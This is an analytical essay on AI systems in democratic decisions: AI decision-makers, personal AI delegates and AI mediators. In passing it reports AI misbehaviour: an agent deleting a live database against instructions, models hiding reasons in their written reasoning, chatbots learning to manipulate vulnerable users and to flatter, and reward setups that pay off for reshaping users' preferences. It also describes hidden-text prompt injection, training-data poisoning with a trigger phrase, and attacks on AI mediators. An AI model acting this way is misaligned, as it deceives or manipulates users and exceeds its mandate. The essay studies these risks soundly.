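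Outsiders can influence the material from which an AI system gets its information. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, and researchers suspect that it was targeting AI systems, because hardly anyone read it. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. That figure may overstate the problem. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with different questions and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. Reliable sources also write little about subjects like a small road contract in a remote province.

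An AI system that can't be bribed can sometimes still be manipulated by an outsider who plants instructions in a document it reads. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, some in white text on a white page, for AI reviewers to praise the paper. A firm bidding for a contract has more to gain from this trick than a scholar does. Developers are working on defences, and a clerk who knows about the trick can look for hidden text.

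An AI system may also lean to one side even if nobody has tampered with it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought that nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. An answer that seems slanted may still be correct, because the facts sometimes favour one party. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted. This is encouraging if the operator wants neutrality, but it also means that the operator can change a system's politics with a sentence or two.

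Finally, a system may depart from its mandate even when nobody manipulates it. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive apologised, and Lemkin restored the data. A ministry might find it harder to undo a payment, so a system should be given authority over a budget only if it keeps to its limits.

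None of this proves that AI systems are generally easier to manipulate than voters. A well-guarded system could well judge a trade agreement better than someone who has read a misleading leaflet, and nobody could scare it with a picture of a closed factory. But its developer and whoever commissions it are the people best placed to manipulate it. The president who controls the broadcasters would have good reason to commission one, because he could tell it to put public order first and let it take its facts from the news he controls.

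### One system or ten million voters

A manipulator had to change just over 100,000 votes to reverse the result of the referendum on the trade agreement. If a single AI system made the decision, he would need to change only that system.

How much this matters depends on how good the system is and how often someone captures it. An earlier example had an electorate that was right in at most 82.5 referendums out of 100, because the evidence available to voters sometimes misled them. Suppose that an AI decision-maker would be right in 90 of them if left alone, but gives the wrong answer whenever someone has captured it. If that happens in a share $c$ of the referendums, the system is right in a share

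$$0.9\,(1-c),$$

which is below 0.825 once $c$ is more than about 8%. Even a system that is right 99 times in 100 when left alone loses its lead if someone captures it one time in six. And nobody would bother to capture it for a vote on the colour of the post boxes, so the decisions it got wrong would tend to be the important ones.

Size protects an electorate from a manipulator who can reach only a limited number of people, but it may not protect an AI model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments in which they planted harmful documents in models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, and that number stayed much the same even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. The fault was trivial (the model produced gibberish when its input contained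 a certain phrase), and the models were small by current standards. It is not known whether so few documents could give a model a political preference.

A shared AI system is easier to attack than ten million separate voters, but it is also easier to protect. A team of inspectors can watch every change to one set of instructions, whereas no one can watch all the information that ten million voters get on their phones. How well inspection protects the system depends largely on who employs the inspectors.

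Running a thousand copies of the system and letting them vote wouldn't help, because they would all have the same biases. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. But Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The better models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built the models.

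### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that something would still be wrong even if engineers built a system that no one could capture and that reliably chose well. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can decide. He holds that a public decision needs more than a good outcome to be legitimate, because the people who have to live with it should also be able to take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. He worries that governments collect the data in secret, but he worries more that the system's reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow even if everything is published.

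Danaher adapts the argument from Estlund's case against epistocracy. An excellent record doesn't give an algorithm authority over people, just as it doesn't give an expert that authority. Danaher considers whether people could resist or adapt, and reaches a gloomy conclusion. He thinks that if they resisted by insisting that humans stay in charge, they would lose much of the benefit of the algorithms. He also doubts that adapting, for instance by improving their own abilities or working in partnership with algorithms, would let them follow what the systems were doing.

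One could object that people don't understand human decisions either. Voters give no reasons on a ballot, and a minister's stated reasons may not be her real ones. But voters don't owe each other a justification the way an official owes one to a firm whose bid she has rejected. People who know how ministers think can also question a minister, and voters can dismiss her if her answers aren't good enough.

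An AI system can give reasons for a decision on request, but they may not be its actual reasons. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to test questions. When one of the company's models changed its answer because of a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more reliable, but a bidder who appeals still needs the actual reason she lost.

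Much simpler technology has already caused this kind of trouble. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It averaged a person's annual income over the year's fortnights and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what she had reported. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe thousands of dollars and have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The scheme was unlawful, and the government eventually had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. People could defeat it partly because the mistake was simple enough to explain to a judge, which would be harder if the mistake were spread over billions of numbers inside a model.

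### Audits, rivals, appeal and recall

Supporters of AI in government can reply that these are faults of design. Auditors could test a system in ways they could not test a minister. They could submit the same bid a thousand times, changing only the firm's name, and see whether the score changed. This would catch many kinds of favouritism, but it would be less likely to catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions, or a system that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

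A government could also publish the instructions. xAI published Grok's after the episode in May 2025. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the company blamed outdated instructions that had become active again. So publication helps only if the system is running the published text, and an inspector from outside the government would have to confirm that. Publication also wouldn't reveal what the system had picked up in training.

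Several competing systems would make capture harder, as long as they didn't all come from one supplier. When the systems disagreed, officials would know that a question needed a closer look. But officials couldn't infer from agreement that the answer was right, because models share some errors.

Appeals meet Danaher's objection best, at least in administration. If a losing bidder can take her case to an official who has the power to change the result and doesn't simply copy the system's score, someone answerable has given her a reason. Albania's court asked for roughly this, and Rama's promise of a process anyone can check by hand has a similar aim. Appeals take up some of the time the system was supposed to save, but most bidders won't appeal.

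An appeal works less well for a choice of goals. If the system has decided that the country should leave the trade agreement, a judge has no rule to check the decision against, and the people who object want a different policy. They need recall, the power to switch the system off or change its aims. If the president held that power, the system would work for him. If a council of experts held it, manipulators would target the council. If the voters held it, they would need to know what the system had been doing, their votes would have to count equally, and the losing side would have to accept the result even if it thought that misleading leaflets had decided it.

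## Can an AI delegate find out what a person would want without manipulation?

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes, bargains or chooses for one person based on a model of their preferences. Unlike an AI decision-maker, it leaves authority with the person. She can correct or dismiss her delegate, and her neighbour's delegate may vote the other way. Delegates could let people take part in far more decisions than they have time to study. But a delegate has to learn what someone wants from what she says and does, and a manipulator may already have influenced both.

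### Predicting how people would vote

Voters usually have to choose between whole packages of policies. In 2018 César Hidalgo suggested that software could help them choose policy by policy without reading every proposal, and called this augmented democracy. It would work in four steps.

1. A person makes some choices between policies.
2. A model learns from her choices, and perhaps from other facts about her.
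3. The model predicts her choices on policies she hasn't considered.
4. A voting rule adds up everyone's actual and predicted choices.

Brennan's simulated oracle would estimate what people would choose if they knew more, but this model predicts what they would choose as they are.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports a test with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. For example, they might have to say whether investing in renewable energy mattered more than subsidising pharmacies. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and then had the models predict the choices of the other half. The four most accurate models were right between 69% and 77% of the time,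 while a coin toss would be right half the time. (The researchers first published this experiment in 2024, so the models are old.)

The models also did better than a simpler method, the bundle rule, in 21 of 24 comparisons. The bundle rule assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time. So the models had learned something about people's opinions beyond their party loyalties.

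But the models had learned it from other people. For these predictions, they used a volunteer's age, education, politics and similar details, but none of her own choices, so they were closer to well-informed stereotypes than to personal delegates. Another test also used some of each person's own choices, which gave better estimates of what the whole group wanted.

Predictions also helped when only a few people had voted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone, and adding predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. But 5% of the volunteers is only 13 people, so almost any extra information would help. When a quarter of the volunteers had voted, adding predictions raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

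All six language models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than other people's. A delegate that is wrong a quarter of the time might still be useful if its errors were random, since random errors do little harm in a large electorate, but uneven errors like these can change the result. Suppose delegates vote in the trade referendum, and 51% of the people they represent want to leave while 49% want to stay. If delegates vote correctly for 75% of those who want to leave and 80% of those who want to stay, only about 48% of the delegates vote to leave. The minority then wins, even though nobody has manipulated anyone and every person has one delegate.

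### Sending a delegate to a discussion

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where delegates also deliberate. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins discussions while she is away. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements other agents propose. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. The user can edit anything her agent has written.

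The opinions that agents wrote from their notes were rather alike. Their average similarity was 0.745 on a measure where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the agents seem to have filled gaps in their notes with what a language model would write regardless of the person.

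A user could correct this if she noticed it, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The others may have been content, but many probably never looked, since people use a delegate to save effort. Even when a user corrects her agent's notes, that doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. Low and colleagues point out that this problem grows as an agent does more for its user.

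They also don't know whether delegated deliberation changes the people it represents. Participants in America in One Room changed their minds after a weekend of talking to people who disagreed with them. But a delegate can encounter the best argument against its user's view without the user ever hearing it.

### When people judge the result

An AI mediator helps people deliberate but doesn't stand in for them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the machine shows the group the drafts it predicts will have the most support. The participants then rank these themselves, criticise the winner, and rank revised versions.

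The machine therefore predicts people's preferences too, but they can correct a wrong prediction within minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at DeepMind, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Some people would welcome that and others would call it unfair, so participants should at least know about it.

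Mediators can also be attacked. Gudiño-Rosero took opinions from the Habermas Machine's British experiment, replaced one opinion in each group with text designed to sway the model, and had ordinary language models write the group statements. With one small model and no defences, about 58% of the statements changed position, for example from opposing a policy to supporting it. Groups without a clear majority view were the most vulnerable. The best combination of defences reduced this to about 20%, but it also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

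No participants read the statements in that test. In a real group, people who mostly opposed a policy would probably notice a statement supporting it, but users who seldom check what their delegates have agreed to might miss it.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should make it easier for people to deliberate but shouldn't do it for them, because people don't learn to understand their opponents when software deliberates in their place. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to combine prediction with participation. Their AI system interviewed people for 45 minutes and predicted their support for proposals such as a higher minimum wage. A display then showed people where the system had placed them among the others, let them dispute the prediction, and played recordings of other people explaining their views. In a randomised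 experiment with 181 people, those who used the display thought the decisions more legitimate, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Such a display may help losers accept a fair result, but a president could use a similar one to reconcile people to an unfair result, so people's feeling that a decision is legitimate isn't enough to show that it is.

### A perfect copy of a mistake

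More accurate predictions would solve some of these problems, but they wouldn't undo manipulation. Suppose a woman buys a herbal tonic every month because a false advertisement convinced her that it prevents colds. Her delegate learns this preference and starts ordering the tonic for her. Whenever somebody asks her whether that is what she wanted, she says yes, so the delegate is right 100% of the time by the standard of the Brazilian test. Yet she is still paying for protection from colds that she isn't getting, and she is now less likely to find out. If she had to buy the tonic herself, she might one day have a cold while buying it and start to doubt that it works.

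A delegate can also keep acting on a manipulated opinion after the person no longer holds it. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, most of AI's effect on people's opinions had faded when researchers asked again months later. A delegate that learned a voter's opinions in the same week as such a conversation and didn't ask her again would keep voting as if the whole effect had lasted.

An AI delegate could tell the woman that the tonic doesn't prevent colds and ask whether she still wants it, but a delegate that asks about everything saves her no time. If it doesn't ask, it has to estimate what she would want if she were better informed, and somebody has to decide how much better informed. She might need to know only that the advertisement was false, or also how her chance of catching a cold compares with everything else she could spend the money on.

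### Extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that an extremely powerful AI system acting for all of humanity should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those extrapolated wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He started from a simpler case, in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

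The woman with the tonic is like Fred. She wants to avoid colds but is wrong about how to do it, and she can confirm this once she learns that the tonic doesn't work. But if she thought faster and became the person she wished to be, her aims might change too. The daughter whose parents taught her that obedience is the highest virtue might reject obedience after a century of reflection, or she might value it even more, and the answer might depend on which books she read first. Nobody can check, so someone who claims she would agree with him if she were wiser can use that claim to justify almost anything.

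Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that extrapolation is only one way to measure what people value. Designers could also use people's current values, or the values they would hold once further reflection no longer changed them. Baum thinks each of these standards is defensible, so a designer can work out which one gives the result they prefer and then defend it with respectable arguments. A public vote on the standard wouldn't settle the matter, since someone would first have to decide whether to count people's actual votes or the votes they would cast if they were wiser.

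Under Yudkowsky's proposal, as Baum quotes it, people could decide by voting only "when people are grown enough to handle it". Until then, somebody else has to judge whether they are ready. An AI delegate doesn't need to be so ambitious. If one missing fact would probably change its user's choice, it can tell her the fact and let her decide. Otherwise, it can act on the preferences she has.

### When it pays to change people

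A delegate can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions and stands in for what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show what can go wrong when those wants change. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would hate this, but the first one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Suppose the system scores each of its actions by how Bob feels at the time. Over $H$ steps, its total score is

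$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is Bob's state of mind then, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the score he would give the action in that state.

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100. If the system shows him one at every step, the total is therefore

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2).$$

If leaving Bob alone scores 0, converting him is the better strategy whenever there are more than two steps. Nobody has told the system to manipulate him, but doing so gets it a higher score because he is easier to please after he has changed.

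One could instead score every action by Bob's original preferences, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. The system would then leave him alone, as he originally wanted. But if somebody else had converted him before the system learned his preferences, it would keep supplying him with conspiracy theories and have no reason to help him stop believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The woman's delegate does the same with her tonic.

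"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of scoring a system when people's preferences change, and finds fault with all of them. Some reward unwelcome influence, while others are so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. We can't tell good influence from bad by the mathematics alone. Suppose Bob dislikes novels until the system shows him Jane Austen's, and he comes to love them. Hayek would call this education, but the numbers could be the same as in a case of manipulation.

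Experiments have since found such behaviour in language models. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

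Training on older data avoids this incentive, but the data doesn't update as users change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that two standard training methods have this problem because they rely on a snapshot of preferences. The snapshot also comes from people whom developers recruit to compare answers, so it may never have matched a particular user's preferences.

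### Duties instead of predictions

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles rather than try to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be what a good assistant does.

An AI delegate could work somewhat as a pharmacist already does. If a customer asks for a tonic to prevent colds, she tells him that it won't prevent them, and sells it to him if he still wants it. She doesn't calculate what he would want after a century of reflection. She would be a bad pharmacist if she took a commission to keep quiet. Similar duties might require a delegate to tell its user about facts that would probably change the user's choice, and forbid it to take money from sellers or campaigns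 or to change the user's aims just to make them easier to satisfy. An inspector can check whether a delegate has followed such rules much more easily than whether it has discovered what its user truly wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research programme, not a finished system, and the negotiations could go badly. Firms that build assistants would send more lawyers than their customers could, and some of the negotiators may have been influenced by manipulation. But a bad rule is at least public, so critics can quote it and campaign against it, which they can't do with a mistake in a private model of one person's better self.

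Baum gives a further reason not to build an AI system that simply follows society's combined values. Anyone who wants to control the system has an incentive to change what people value, how the system measures it, or who counts as a member of society. They could ask loaded questions, spread propaganda or keep opponents from taking part. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values.

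Baum counts any action that changes the result in one's favour as manipulation, so his term also covers teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. We therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. He argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are.

Elections also give people a reason to manipulate voters, and democracy has survived that. But in an election, people vote on a particular question on a particular day. If a system inferred people's values from everything they bought, watched and said, every advertisement could influence its decisions. Baum suggests that designers could give AI systems some values that don't depend on public opinion, such as increasing happiness. That would make propaganda less effective, but whoever chose those values would have power over everyone who disagreed with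 them.

### Harari's sidekick

In his 2018 essay, Harari suggested an antivirus program for the brain. An AI "sidekick" would learn its user's weaknesses, perhaps for funny cat videos or infuriating stories about Donald Trump, and block them for her. Such an assistant could also notice that she has paid for a streaming service for four months without watching anything, ask whether she wants to cancel, and then handle the telephone call and both offers to stay. Assistants could help students escape a market trap by asking each of them whether she would leave TikTok if most of her friends did, and closing the accounts only if enough agreed.

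But to protect someone from her weaknesses, an assistant needs a list of them, which a manipulator could also use, so it matters who supplies the assistant. A company that sells advertising would be protecting users from the same impulses that earn it money. A government could offer a free assistant, but the president who controls the broadcasters would willingly supply one that classed reports of closed clinics as upsetting material. A firm that users pay, as they pay a solicitor, has a better reason to be loyal to them, though richer people would probably get better protection. Competition between suppliers would help if users could take their notes and settings with them when they switched.

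A user can easily check some of an assistant's work, such as whether it has cancelled a subscription, by looking at her bank statement. She will find it much harder to judge how it filters the news, because she can't see what it has hidden. Manipulation is also harder to filter than computer viruses, because people broadly agree about what a virus is, but nobody has a definition of manipulation that a filter could apply reliably. An infuriating story may be true, so the anger it provokes doesn't prove that it is manipulative.

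An assistant that labels a doubtful story is therefore safer than one that removes it. If an assistant does remove things, it should follow limits the user has set herself, as the participants did with their social media apps, and keep a list of what it has removed. She could then ask a competing assistant to check the list for mistakes. The behaviour of Habermolt's users suggests that few people would bother, so somebody independent of the supplier should inspect a sample. In the president's country the inspector would probably work for him, so viewers there would need an assistant from a supplier he couldn't threaten, and he would have a strong reason to ban it.
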